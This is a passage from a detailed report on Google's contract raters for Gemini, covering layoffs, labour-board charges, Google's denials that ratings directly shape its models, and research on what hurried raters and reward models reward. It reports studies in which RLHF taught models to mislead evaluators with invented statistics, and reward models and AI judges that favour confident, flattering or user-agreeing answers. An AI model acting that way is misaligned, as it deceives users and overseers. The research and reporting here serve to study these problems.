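In August 2025, GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI. Lauzon received his termination email on 15 August. When he asked why, the company cited a "ramp-down on the project". Hundreds of GlobalLogic's raters had already lost their jobs between January and May, when their number fell from about 1,800 to 1,400. If the company hired nobody between May and August, the August cuts left about 1,200, a third fewer than at the start of the year.

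Workers offered two explanations for the dismissals. Some believed that they had trained their replacement, a reasonable fear given WIRED's documents. Others thought GlobalLogic was punishing them for complaining about pay and conditions. The headline of Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* states the second explanation as fact, but the story attributes it to the employees. Neither explanation is proved. A client can also end a project because it has enough data or has found a cheaper supplier, and several hundred people is a large number to dismiss to stop a union campaign.

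Layoffs earlier in the year had already put pressure on the remaining raters. Before the August cuts, a Digitive contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the layoffs had made the estimated time for a task "the almighty driver". Raters did not know whether they were faster or slower than their colleagues, and some exhausted themselves trying to stay ahead. A rater in that position has little reason to spend ten extra minutes checking a claim that looks right.

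### The union's survey of American data workers

TechEquity and AWU-CWA, the union trying to organise GlobalLogic's raters, surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025. The Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) announced the results on 30 September, about two weeks after the Guardian and WIRED stories.

The respondents worked for 28 companies, with the largest numbers at Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then distributed it through social media and workers' networks. People with a grievance or friends in the union were probably more likely to answer. The percentages describe those 160 people and cannot be applied precisely to the whole industry or to GlobalLogic, for which the report gives no separate results.

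Even so, the survey answers resemble what GlobalLogic's raters told journalists. About 69% of respondents had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these, at least 55 people, thought it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because they lacked time. Gemini's raters had less freedom to do so, because the December 2024 guidance did not list a short deadline as a reason for skipping. Only 15% of respondents considered their training highly effective, and only 14% found the standards for keeping their job completely clear.

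The best-known figure, that 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, makes the problem sound more frequent than the answers show. It appears to count everyone except the 13% who replied "never". About 46% said it happened several times a week or more, and another 37% said at least once a month. That is still a lot of people, but getting an unfamiliar task once a month is different from the daily problem that the super rater with the astrophysics question described.

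### The labour board complaints

Levario's dismissal led to the first NLRB charge concerning GlobalLogic's raters. In January 2025, he and other union members used the company's social channels to circulate a survey about pay. GlobalLogic then restricted the channels and, in February, fired him for breaking the new policy, shortly after he had filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. The union filed the charge on 18 February, and the NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) lists the allegations as retaliation and coercive rules. On 30 May the union amended that charge and filed another, which the NLRB's second docket of that name (2025) lists as alleging an unlawful discharge.

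The February charge was still open in December 2025, and the May charge was still open in April 2026. The NLRB lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed one of its members, so it could not decide cases for much of that year. An individual filed a further charge in Jacksonville, Florida, on 12 December 2025. The NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025) does not identify the person's job, so the case may be unrelated to Google's AI. The charge was still open in November 2026.

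None of the three charges names Google as an employer, unlike the Appen raters' 2023 charge and the case of the Accenture writers and analysts, with whom the NLRB ordered Google to bargain in April 2026. Google replied that it "does not control the employment terms or conditions" of those workers, according to Bloomberg Law. Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026) reports that Google and the union then asked different federal appeals courts to review the order. A decision against Google would not automatically cover GlobalLogic's raters, but it could help them argue that they should negotiate deadlines with Google itself.

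If the NLRB finds that GlobalLogic broke the law, it can order the company to change its policy and reinstate workers with back pay, but Eidelson notes that it cannot impose punitive damages. The NLRB does not judge whether 15 minutes is long enough to check an answer.

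## Google's claim that ratings do not directly shape the model

When reporters asked Google about its raters in 2023, 2024 and 2025, it denied each time that ratings "directly" affect its AI. If Google never uses ratings to train Gemini, the raters' haste and lack of expertise can explain much less about the chatbot's style. But the denial could mean several things, some of which conflict with what Google has published about training its models.

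### What Google said in 2023, 2024 and 2025

Google gave the July 2023 statement to Alba, the December 2024 statement to Engadget and the September 2025 statement to the Guardian. The website casilli.fr reposted the Guardian article in full.

| Date | Workers in the story | What ratings do not "directly impact" | What Google said ratings are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Appen and Accenture staff working on Bard | "the output of our models" | "more precise feedback to improve these models" |
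| December 2024 | GlobalLogic raters working on Gemini | "our algorithms" | Measuring "how well our systems are working" |
| September 2025 | GlobalLogic raters working on Gemini and AI Overviews | "our algorithms or models" | Measuring "how well our systems are working" |

Google's 2023 denial is narrow because all training data affects a chatbot's answers indirectly. The model produces an answer from the user's prompt and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and training data affects the answer only by changing those parameters. Google could have made the same denial about every book and web page Bard learned from. In the same reply, Google said it collected ratings to improve the models.

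By December 2024, Google no longer mentioned improving models and had replaced "the output of our models" with "algorithms". In machine learning, an algorithm is a procedure, such as the rule for adjusting a model's parameters. A rating could change the parameters without changing the procedure. Google may not have intended this distinction, since many people call a whole AI system an algorithm.

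The 2025 statement closes that gap by adding "or models", which makes it the strongest denial of the three. Taken literally, it excludes using ratings to train a reward model, because a reward model is also a model. Google has not said whether the change reflects a new way of using ratings. Google could also have been describing different groups of workers, or its press office could have chosen different words.

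All three statements are about ratings. Google could train a model on the answers that contractors wrote or rewrote without contradicting any of them.

### The same words about search raters

The later wording comes almost unchanged from Google's descriptions of its search raters. In *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, Sullivan (2020), then Google's public liaison for Search, called search ratings "a data point" that, "when taken in aggregate", helps Google measure "how well our systems are working". He added that a rating "does not directly impact" where a page ranks. Google used similar wording in a later introduction to its rater guidelines.

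In Search, Google's denial means that ratings do not directly move pages, although raters help to decide which pages move by influencing which changes Google launches. Suppose Google is considering a change that favours recipe pages with photographs of each step. Raters compare results with and without the change for a few hundred searches, and most prefer the results with it. Google then launches the change, and thousands of recipe pages move up, including many that no rater ever saw.

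According to Sullivan, Google ran 62,937 of these side-by-side experiments in 2019, and they helped it make more than 3,600 improvements that year. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* lists 124,942 side-by-side experiments and 4,781 launches for 2023. Google states there that it launches a change only if it can show that the change makes things better for people. Ratings can therefore have great influence without any "direct" effect.

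Haynes, a search consultant, reports that Sullivan denied in 2018 that Google used raters' data for machine learning. But in July 2022, Google added a sentence to its guidelines saying that ratings also improve search engines by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results.

In November 2023, Google (2023) reminded website owners that ratings "don't directly influence ranking". Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), which appeared the same month, stated that ratings give its systems "positive and negative examples". This could mean examples for engineers to study, but the phrase is also a normal description of training data.

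An antitrust case provides stronger evidence that search ratings have trained a model. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Hobo Web, a search consultant's site, quotes the judge's finding that a ranking model called RankEmbed relied on two main sources, search logs and scores from the human raters whom Google uses to measure the quality of its results. So Google used the same scores to measure Search and to train part of it.

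RankEmbed turns a search and a web page each into a list of numbers. It measures how well they match by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. If the search becomes (2, 1) and the page becomes (3, 1), the match is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Training on raters' scores changes how the model produces these numbers, so a high score for one carrot cake recipe can also improve the match for similar recipes that nobody rated.

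Search Engine Roundtable (2025) cautions that some statements in the court documents came from people outside Google and may not describe Search today. This matters less for RankEmbed, because PPC Land, a trade news site, attributes the account to testimony by Pandu Nayak of Google. RankEmbed is one of many systems that affect ranking, however, and the finding does not directly apply to Gemini.

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the current instructions for search raters, is dated 11 September 2025, the day the Guardian published Google's strongest denial about Gemini. In it, Google tells search raters that no single rating can move a page, but that ratings also improve search engines by providing examples. Search raters and Gemini raters do different work, so the guidelines don't contradict the denial. But at least in Search, Google's phrases "not directly" and "to measure" do not rule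 out training.

### Four ways to read the denial

Google's statements about Gemini could mean any of the following.

| Reading | What it allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No single rating changes an answer | Training on ratings in bulk, or using them to choose a model | One rater's judgement changing what users see |
| These ratings serve only for evaluation | Choosing which model to release, or finding faults for engineers to fix | Training the chatbot, a reward model or an automatic rater on these ratings |
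| These raters' work is separate from the preference data used in training | Evaluation, and training on their rewritten answers or safety labels | Training a reward model on their choices between answers |
| Ratings act through a reward model or automatic rater | Raters' shared habits influencing a very large number of answers | Using a rating itself as an example for the chatbot to learn from |

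The readings overlap. For example, if Google uses these ratings only for evaluation, it also keeps them out of the preference data. But Google could keep a contractor's comparisons out of the preference data and still train on the answers the contractor's workers rewrote.

**No single rating.** This is what Google tells its search raters, and it is almost certainly true of Gemini as well. Suppose 1,000 raters compare a short answer with a long one, and 600 prefer the long one. Under the formula for reward models used earlier for the consensus meetings, the reward model should score the long answer higher by

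ln(600 / 400) = 0.405.

If one more rater prefers the long answer, the difference rises to 0.410, a change too small to notice. If a new deadline leads 100 more raters to prefer it, the difference more than doubles, to 0.847. The raters' accounts mostly describe conditions that affect everyone on a project, and this reading of Google's claim does not rule out the effect of such conditions.

The most natural reading of the 2024 and 2025 statements is that Google uses the ratings only for evaluation. That would rule out the main way raters could teach Gemini a style, but they would still have influence when Google chooses between models.

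That influence could build up. Suppose Google trains two candidates for each release, and the share of long answers varies randomly between candidates with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The higher of two such values is on average about 0.56 standard deviations (1/√π), or 1.1 points, above the mean. If raters always preferred the candidate with more long answers, Google always released it, and each new pair started from the previous winner, the share would rise by about 11 points over ten releases. In practice the effect would be much weaker, because Google also considers accuracy, safety, speed and cost.

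Google may buy preference data from one supplier and evaluation from another. In that case, Gemini could have been trained on human preferences, as Google's technical documents describe, even if Appen's or GlobalLogic's ratings do not directly shape the model. The deadlines those workers described would then be weak evidence of the preferences Gemini learned, unless the other supplier's staff worked under similar deadlines.

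In RLHF, raters influence the chatbot only through the reward model, so a company could call their influence indirect. This would fit the 2023 statement about "the output of our models". It fits the 2025 statement only if "our models" means just the ones that people outside Google can use.

### What Google's documents show about Bard

Hsiao and Collins, the Google vice presidents responsible for Bard's product and research, wrote in *Try Bard and share your feedback* (2023) that Google was using human feedback and evaluation to improve its systems. The announcement, published the day Bard opened to the public, is too general to distinguish between the four readings, since a company can improve a system by testing it or by training it.

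Google's 2023 overview of Bard was more specific. Evaluators suggested better answers, which Google used as fine-tuning data, and Google also used RLHF to train the chatbot on human preferences. At least some evaluators therefore helped train Bard as well as measure its quality, since it learned to imitate some of the answers they wrote.

Google revised the overview several times and eventually renamed it for Gemini. In its own copy of the 25 July 2024 version, Google says that evaluators assess the quality of answers, identify what to improve and suggest solutions. It adds that this feedback "becomes part of the Gemini learning process" and refers readers to its description of post-training. The methods described there are fine-tuning and RLHF, in which a reward model learns from answers "rated relative to one another".

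Less than five months later, Google told Engadget that ratings were a data point for measuring its systems. Both accounts can be accurate if Google uses some evaluators' feedback to train Gemini and other ratings only to measure it. The overview shows that raters have a part in training, but someone who read only the statement to Engadget would probably conclude that they don't.

Google also says in the overview that it will use feedback to train Gemini to stay neutral on controversial political issues, though that feedback might come from users as well as evaluators.

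### Gemini and Gemma

For Gemini 1.0, Google trained reward models on raters' preferences and also measured finished models with what *Gemini* calls "human-preference evaluations".

Google used human ratings to train Gemma, a family of smaller models that it released for anyone to download in 2024. In its report on Gemma, Google says it trained a reward model on raters' choices between pairs of answers, and that this was similar to its method for Gemini. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, adds that the reward model was larger than the model it was used to train, and that Google penalised Gemma for moving too far from its fine-tuned version.

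The penalty affects how strongly raters' preferences shape the final style. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives answer *y*, *r*(*y*) the reward model's score, and *β* the strength of the penalty. In theory, training with a penalty of this kind leads towards a model that gives each answer with probability

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*).

Suppose the fine-tuned model is equally likely to give a short answer or a long one, and 60% of raters prefer the long one, which makes the long answer's score 0.405 higher. The table shows how often the trained model would give the long answer under three invented values of *β*.

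| Penalty strength (*β*) | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The model reproduces the raters' split when the penalty is strong, but when it is weak, the model nearly always does what a modest majority of raters prefer. RLHF can therefore exaggerate a small shared preference, even though each rating has a negligible effect and acts only through the reward model.

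The evidence that Google trained on human preferences is strongest for models up to the middle of 2024. If newfacade's notes on Gemini 2.5 are right about the shift towards automated rewards, some human ratings may have lost their influence by 2025, while others may have gained influence because they were used to train the automated systems that took over. Google may not have trained Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 with the same mixture of human ratings and automated rewards it used for Gemini 1.0.

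### The case for Google's account

None of these documents names the contractor whose ratings trained a reward model. Google used many suppliers, including Scale AI, and the people who produced Gemini's preference data may never have worked for Appen or GlobalLogic. Google's overview also describes the people who write or review fine-tuning examples as "experts", which is a poor description of a generalist rater assigned a question about astrophysics.

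Google also has a good technical reason to keep some ratings out of training. A test becomes less useful once a model has learned from its questions, because a high score may reflect memory more than ability. According to the July 2024 overview, Google searches its initial training data for evaluation material and removes it. It would be sensible to keep raters' evaluations separate from the preference data for the same reason.

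Google knows how it uses the ratings, but workers may well assume they are training a model when they are only testing it, particularly if reporters and recruiters call them AI trainers.

The raters' tasks, however, could serve for either testing or training. One GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that, besides comparing answers, she sometimes had to "stump the model", which means writing a prompt that it would answer badly. Google could use such prompts as test questions or as training material.

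Other evidence makes a complete separation between ratings and training less likely. Google credits raters with helping to "train and test Gemini", and GlobalLogic's staff rewrote answers as well as rating them, much like the evaluators in Google's overview who suggest solutions. Paying for thousands of careful comparisons and never training on any of them would also be wasteful, though Google might accept that cost to keep its tests reliable.

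### Which readings survive

We can safely accept that no single rating changes an answer. But the same is true of nearly every individual piece of training data, so this gives no reason to doubt that raters as a group affect Gemini's style.

Google itself describes training on human preferences, so the claim that ratings serve only for evaluation cannot be true of everyone who rates its chatbot. It could still be true of particular projects. It is plausible for the comparisons with Claude, which Google specifically said were for evaluation. It is harder to accept for the Bard ratings in Alba's story, which Google said it collected "to improve these models", although test results can also help to improve a model.

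Appen's and GlobalLogic's ratings may still have been separate from the preference data. This reading best reconciles Google's statements with its technical documents, but Google has not published evidence that confirms it. If WIRED's documents accurately describe the work of GlobalLogic's raters, those raters may have shaped an automatic rater even if none of their choices went into the preference data.

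It is well documented that ratings influenced Gemini 1.0 through a reward model, but not that any named contractor's ratings did. If GlobalLogic's ratings in 2025 had this kind of influence, Google's latest denial would be true only on a loose reading, in which "our models" excludes the models that score answers during training.

Most probably, some of the contractors' ratings trained a model and others only tested one. Google could settle most of the question by stating whether comparisons made by Appen's or GlobalLogic's staff were ever used to train a reward model or an automatic rater. Until it does, its denials are a reason to be cautious about claiming that a particular deadline or instruction changed Gemini, but they do not show that the raters had no influence on its style.

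## What hurried raters without expertise tend to reward

If Google trained a reward model on its contractors' comparisons, the effect on the chatbot's style would depend on which answers the contractors preferred. Google has not published their choices, but since 2023 researchers have tested how people and reward models judge answers that sound sure, admit doubt or contain mistakes. None of these experiments observed Google's raters, and some tested only reward models.

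### How missed errors become a reward

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry rule, the formula used earlier for the consensus meetings. It puts the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*A − *r*B))), where *r*A and *r*B are the answers' scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. In training, the model predicts this chance for each pair and receives a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the chance it gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.11 if that chance was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. When many raters judge the same pair, the average penalty is lowest if the predicted chance equals the share of raters who chose A, whatever their reasons.

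In an invented example, a user asks when *Moonwalker* came out. One answer is assertive and wrong: "It came out in 1983." The other is hedged and correct: "I think it was 1988, but I'm not certain." Suppose every rater who spots the error chooses the correct answer, and the rest choose the assertive one 70% of the time.

| Raters who spot the error | Comparisons the wrong answer wins | Its lead in reward |
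|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 |
| About 29% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 56% | +0.24 |
| 10% | 63% | +0.53 |

If fewer than about 29% of raters spot the error, the reward model scores the wrong date higher. RLHF can then amplify that preference, as in the Gemma example. With the weakest penalty used there (*β* = 0.1), a model that was equally likely to give either answer before RLHF would afterwards give the wrong date about 4% of the time if 40% of raters had spotted the error, but 92% of the time if 20% had.

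A tight deadline could therefore change the chatbot's answer by reducing the number of raters who check the date. The threshold also depends on how much the other raters like an assertive tone. If they choose the assertive answer with probability *a*, the wrong answer wins whenever the share of raters who spot the error is below 1 − 1/(2*a*). This threshold is 17% if *a* is 60%, and 38% if *a* is 80%. If the other raters have no preference for assertive answers, the wrong answer cannot win a majority.

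### Assertive mistakes are harder to notice

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* provides the best evidence on how many errors people notice. In 2023, the researchers gave five language models hidden instructions about style, including one to sound cautious and uncertain and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 more carefully themselves. The table leaves out answers in which a model refused the request.

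| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of these three styles, the crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, though these contained the most. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught only about one in eleven errors in the assertive answers and a little over half in the cautious ones. The percentages probably rest on about 60 answers per style, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The researchers also generally used the majority verdict on each answer, so some crowdworkers may have noticed errors but been outvoted.

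Like Google's generalist raters, these crowdworkers were not specialists and had to look for several kinds of error in each answer. The study mentions no deadline, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so a pair typically took them less than three minutes. Their instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, so access to a search engine did not prevent the problem. Because they were paid a fixed amount per pair, they had a reason not to search much.

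In a separate part of the study, one group of crowdworkers gave each of 900 answers an overall score, and another group marked the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. If Google's raters judged the same way, a chatbot that said "I don't know" would usually score worse than one that guessed.

Assertiveness and overall quality were also strongly correlated, at 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. Good answers may simply sound more assured, so this doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises scores. One model, Cohere's Command 52B, got similar quality scores to Meta's Llama 2 but sounded less assertive. The researchers thought Llama 2's RLHF training might explain the difference, but called the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

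### Three minutes to judge an argument

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage. For each question, they saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes, the same as the shortest deadline in the leaked Bard documents. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which would take around 16 minutes to read at the speed assumed for the Civil War answer.

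In a second experiment, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues compared how often evaluators approved wrong answers from the same model before and after RLHF.

| What the reward was based on | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
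| Judgements of similar arguments by people without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| The two easiest tests of a program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate, but people found their mistakes more convincing. One question was about the effects of open-access publishing. Before RLHF, the model defended the wrong answer in general terms. Afterwards it added quotations with invented statistics, and an evaluator commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Both versions began "I think Answer B is right", so the model had become more convincing by adding details that looked like evidence, not by removing a hedge. Hanna had feared this when she criticised Bard's guidelines.

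This experiment cannot show how much harm the deadline did, because every evaluator had one. The second row of the table also suggests that hurry is not the only cause. The reward model used there learned from people who had no time limit, yet RLHF still made the chatbot's errors more persuasive. Giving Google's raters more time might therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

In some respects the evaluators had better conditions than Google's raters. They were given the relevant passage, and a correct verdict earned them $3 instead of $1.50. They also judged finished models, so their mistakes did not affect training. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over fully to a much larger model with different safeguards.

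### How much raters dislike doubt

When raters miss an error, the wrong answer gains an advantage only if they also prefer its tone. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a preference in four public collections of comparisons that developers had used to train an open reward model. They searched the chosen and rejected texts for hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and expressions of strong certainty, such as "I'm certain".

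Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strong certainty was also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore seemed to prefer plain statements to both hedges and strong certainty. This fits Google's February 2023 instructions to employees, which led to plainly worded corrections without asking employees to sound certain.

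The preference was weak. Zhou and colleagues report that raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones when the two competed. The plain text won about 55% of the time if that means nine percentage points, or about 52% if it is a ratio. If either figure replaces the invented 70%, the wrong answer about *Moonwalker* loses once 5% to 8% of raters spot the error. However, the collections include long texts in which a hedge may be easy to overlook. In a one-line answer, "but I'm not certain" is half the text and could put raters off much more.

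Zhou and colleagues also tested the reward model trained on these collections, using only the opening words of answers about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strongly certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, far more often than they did. Some of the gap may be an artefact of testing isolated phrases, but a reward model's scores can clearly exaggerate raters' preferences.

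Readers tend to take plain wording as a sign of confidence. In another experiment, 25 people saw a difficult question about a capital city and the opening words of an AI's answer, then decided whether to rely on the answer. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that claimed certainty. They relied on hedged statements only about 10% of the time. A rater who rewards plain wording may therefore unintentionally train a chatbot to sound sure.

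People do not always agree about how sure a phrase sounds. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), annotators rated the certainty of models' phrases as weak, moderate or strong. Another annotator's judgement matched the group's label 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language. A guideline to reward "appropriate confidence" would therefore leave raters some room to disagree.

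Developers used comparisons like the ones in these collections for training, so the raters who made them had jobs more like those of Google's raters than participants in the other experiments did. But the results do not separate hurried raters from careful ones, or experts from lay people.

### Reward models that favour stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models without human raters. They took pairs of answers, one known to be better than the other, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each. When two copies of the same answer differed only in that number, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher number higher, even if the answer was the worse of its pair. When the worse answer was given a high confidence number and the better one a low number, the reward models made many more mistakes.

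Chatbots trained on human preferences showed a similar pattern. On common-sense questions, they nearly always gave their own answers a high confidence score, while versions from before that training used more of the scale. Because the data for reward models rarely includes numerical confidence scores, raters had probably never compared "Confidence: 9" with "Confidence: 2". The reward models may have extended a milder preference in the training data to answers with these scores.

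Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other changes the reward during RLHF to

*r* = *r*₀ + 2 × (*r*₀ − *m*) × (*s* − 0.5),

where *r*₀ is the score without the confidence line, *m* is a running average of recent scores and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points. If it scores one point below average, the same confidence costs 0.8 points, and stating 10% confidence adds 0.8. On a set of school maths problems, the first remedy reduced one model's average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

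Both remedies use the original ratings to identify good answers. If hurried raters had preferred the wrong date for *Moonwalker*, either remedy would reward the chatbot for stating that date with high confidence.

### Direct answers, padding and vagueness in newer models

Reward models have improved since 2024, but many still score direct answers above hedged ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers to factual and maths questions. An ideal reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five scored the plain wrong answers above the hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it fell by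 an average of 22.6%.

This is the same choice as in the *Moonwalker* example, but made by a model. Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias without collecting new ratings, by finding and removing the direction in each model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones. The corrected models tended to prefer direct answers on questions they judged correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a standard test stayed at 70.1%. So a company with biased ratings doesn't have to end up with an overconfident chatbot. None of the five reward models came from Google, so the results don't show whether Google's had the bias or a correction for it.

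The same method did not fix the models' tendency to agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise judged correctly. Training can also overcorrect a bias. An older model favored long answers, but several newer ones, trained to avoid that mistake, sometimes rated a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

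Reward models may contribute more to padded answers than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more technical, more flattering, vaguer or formatted as lists. For each feature, they showed 100 pairs of answers to people and to four reward models, and took the majority view of three people on each pair.

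| Change to the answer | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, with nothing useful added | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| More technical jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

Most of the raters were online workers who had rated AI before. They earned $1 per comparison, or $15 an hour, so each judgement took about four minutes, including writing a reason. That is not much longer than Bard's shortest documented deadline, yet these raters rejected padding and jargon most of the time. Padding and jargon are easier to notice while reading than a wrong date, so short deadlines are more likely to make raters miss factual errors than prefer a wordy style. Having to give a reason may also have made these raters more careful.

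People's choices can still create the bias that reward models exaggerate. In a sample of the reward models' training data, structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time. The answers with jargon may have won slightly more often because they were better in other ways, but a reward model can learn to give higher scores for the jargon itself.

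Vagueness is relevant to Gemini because a vague answer can be assertive. "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" expresses no doubt, but it gives a rater almost nothing to check. The reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the pairs themselves, because many of the questions required specialist knowledge, and they often preferred the more specific answer. No lay raters judged them, so the experiment can't show whether Google's generalists would have made the same mistake as the reward models.

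Three commercial chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged the pairs. Together they preferred flattering answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If Google replaced its raters with an automatic rater that had this bias, Gemini could become more flattering even though the people in the study did not favor flattery.

### What pooling and expert checks can fix

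Using several raters per answer removes random mistakes, but the result depends on how a company combines their judgements. In the *Moonwalker* example, if 20% of raters spot the error, each rater has a 56% chance of choosing the wrong answer, and that answer wins a majority vote of five independent raters about 61% of the time. If 40% spot the error, the wrong answer wins only about 35% of the time. Majority voting therefore helps when most raters would choose correctly on their own, and makes the result worse when most would not.

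Combining raters' evidence works better than counting their votes. If five raters each independently have a 20% chance of finding an error, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them finds it. A simple majority vote would usually miss the error, but a company that asked for sources and let one well-supported correction overrule the other votes would usually get the right answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* similarly suggests combining ratings carefully and using trained, motivated raters.

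Raters who share the same working conditions also provide less independent information than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, the raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent people, because each group's judgements overlap by a factor of

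1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9.

Adding more groups would not correct a bias they all share. For example, if strain makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer one kind of answer in a fifth of all ratings, overall support for that kind of answer rises from 50% to 53%, and its lead in reward becomes 0.12.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters, and they write mainly about distress rather than time pressure. They suggest that people who repeatedly read disturbing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. If Gemini's moderators developed this preference, it would make the chatbot warmer in conversations about loss or crisis, but it would not explain why the chatbot confidently states a wrong date.

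Expert checks address the cause more directly, because they increase the share of raters who recognise the error. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues replaced fallible human judgements with correct labels, models trained on those labels became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. Google's medical researchers used clinicians for a similar reason, but the December 2024 rule made expert checks less likely at GlobalLogic.

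### When people value caution

A well-placed hedge can improve people's decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked with an AI partner and could accept or reject what it told them. When the researchers added hedges only to the partner's mistakes, people accepted 34% of the mistakes instead of 59%. Their acceptance of correct statements did not change significantly.

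In practice, a chatbot has to decide for itself when to hedge. When the AI partner did this, it flagged 29 mistakes but also 13 correct statements, and people's decisions did not improve significantly. Raters who find that a chatbot hedges at random can reasonably prefer answers without hedges.

People use hedges better when they learn whether the answer was right. Zhou and colleagues ran a quiz in which participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got feedback after each question. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, participants soon learned to trust its confident answers and ignore the hedged ones, and they made the right decision 97% of the time. Google's raters had no such feedback about users, so a rater who preferred a confident wrong answer would not find out that somebody had relied on it.

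Users also seem to value a range of viewpoints on some subjects. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Clarity explained 48% of the votes, thoroughness 39% and accuracy 29%, and a vote could have more than one reason. In the social sciences, one of the most distinctive reasons was "diversity", which includes considering several viewpoints.

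These reasons came from GPT-4o, not the voters, although 50 people who reviewed a selection of the votes agreed with its explanation more than 70% of the time. Chatbot Arena's voters were also users with their own questions, not contractors with a deadline. But if Google's raters had similar tastes, they could have rewarded plain statements about facts and several viewpoints on social questions without being told to. A preference for several viewpoints would reinforce Google's policy of neutral answers, which makes it difficult to separate the raters' influence from the company's.

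## How confident and how hedged Gemini's answers are, and what else could explain it

The experiments suggest that raters in a hurry can push a chatbot towards wrong answers stated without hedging. How well this describes Gemini depends on the version. In late 2025, Google's newest models guessed on most of the questions they could not answer correctly. By October 2026, Gemini 4 declined such questions more often than any other model in the same test. There is less evidence on hedging, and it shows balanced answers to political questions more clearly than heavy use of caveats.

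### How often Gemini guesses

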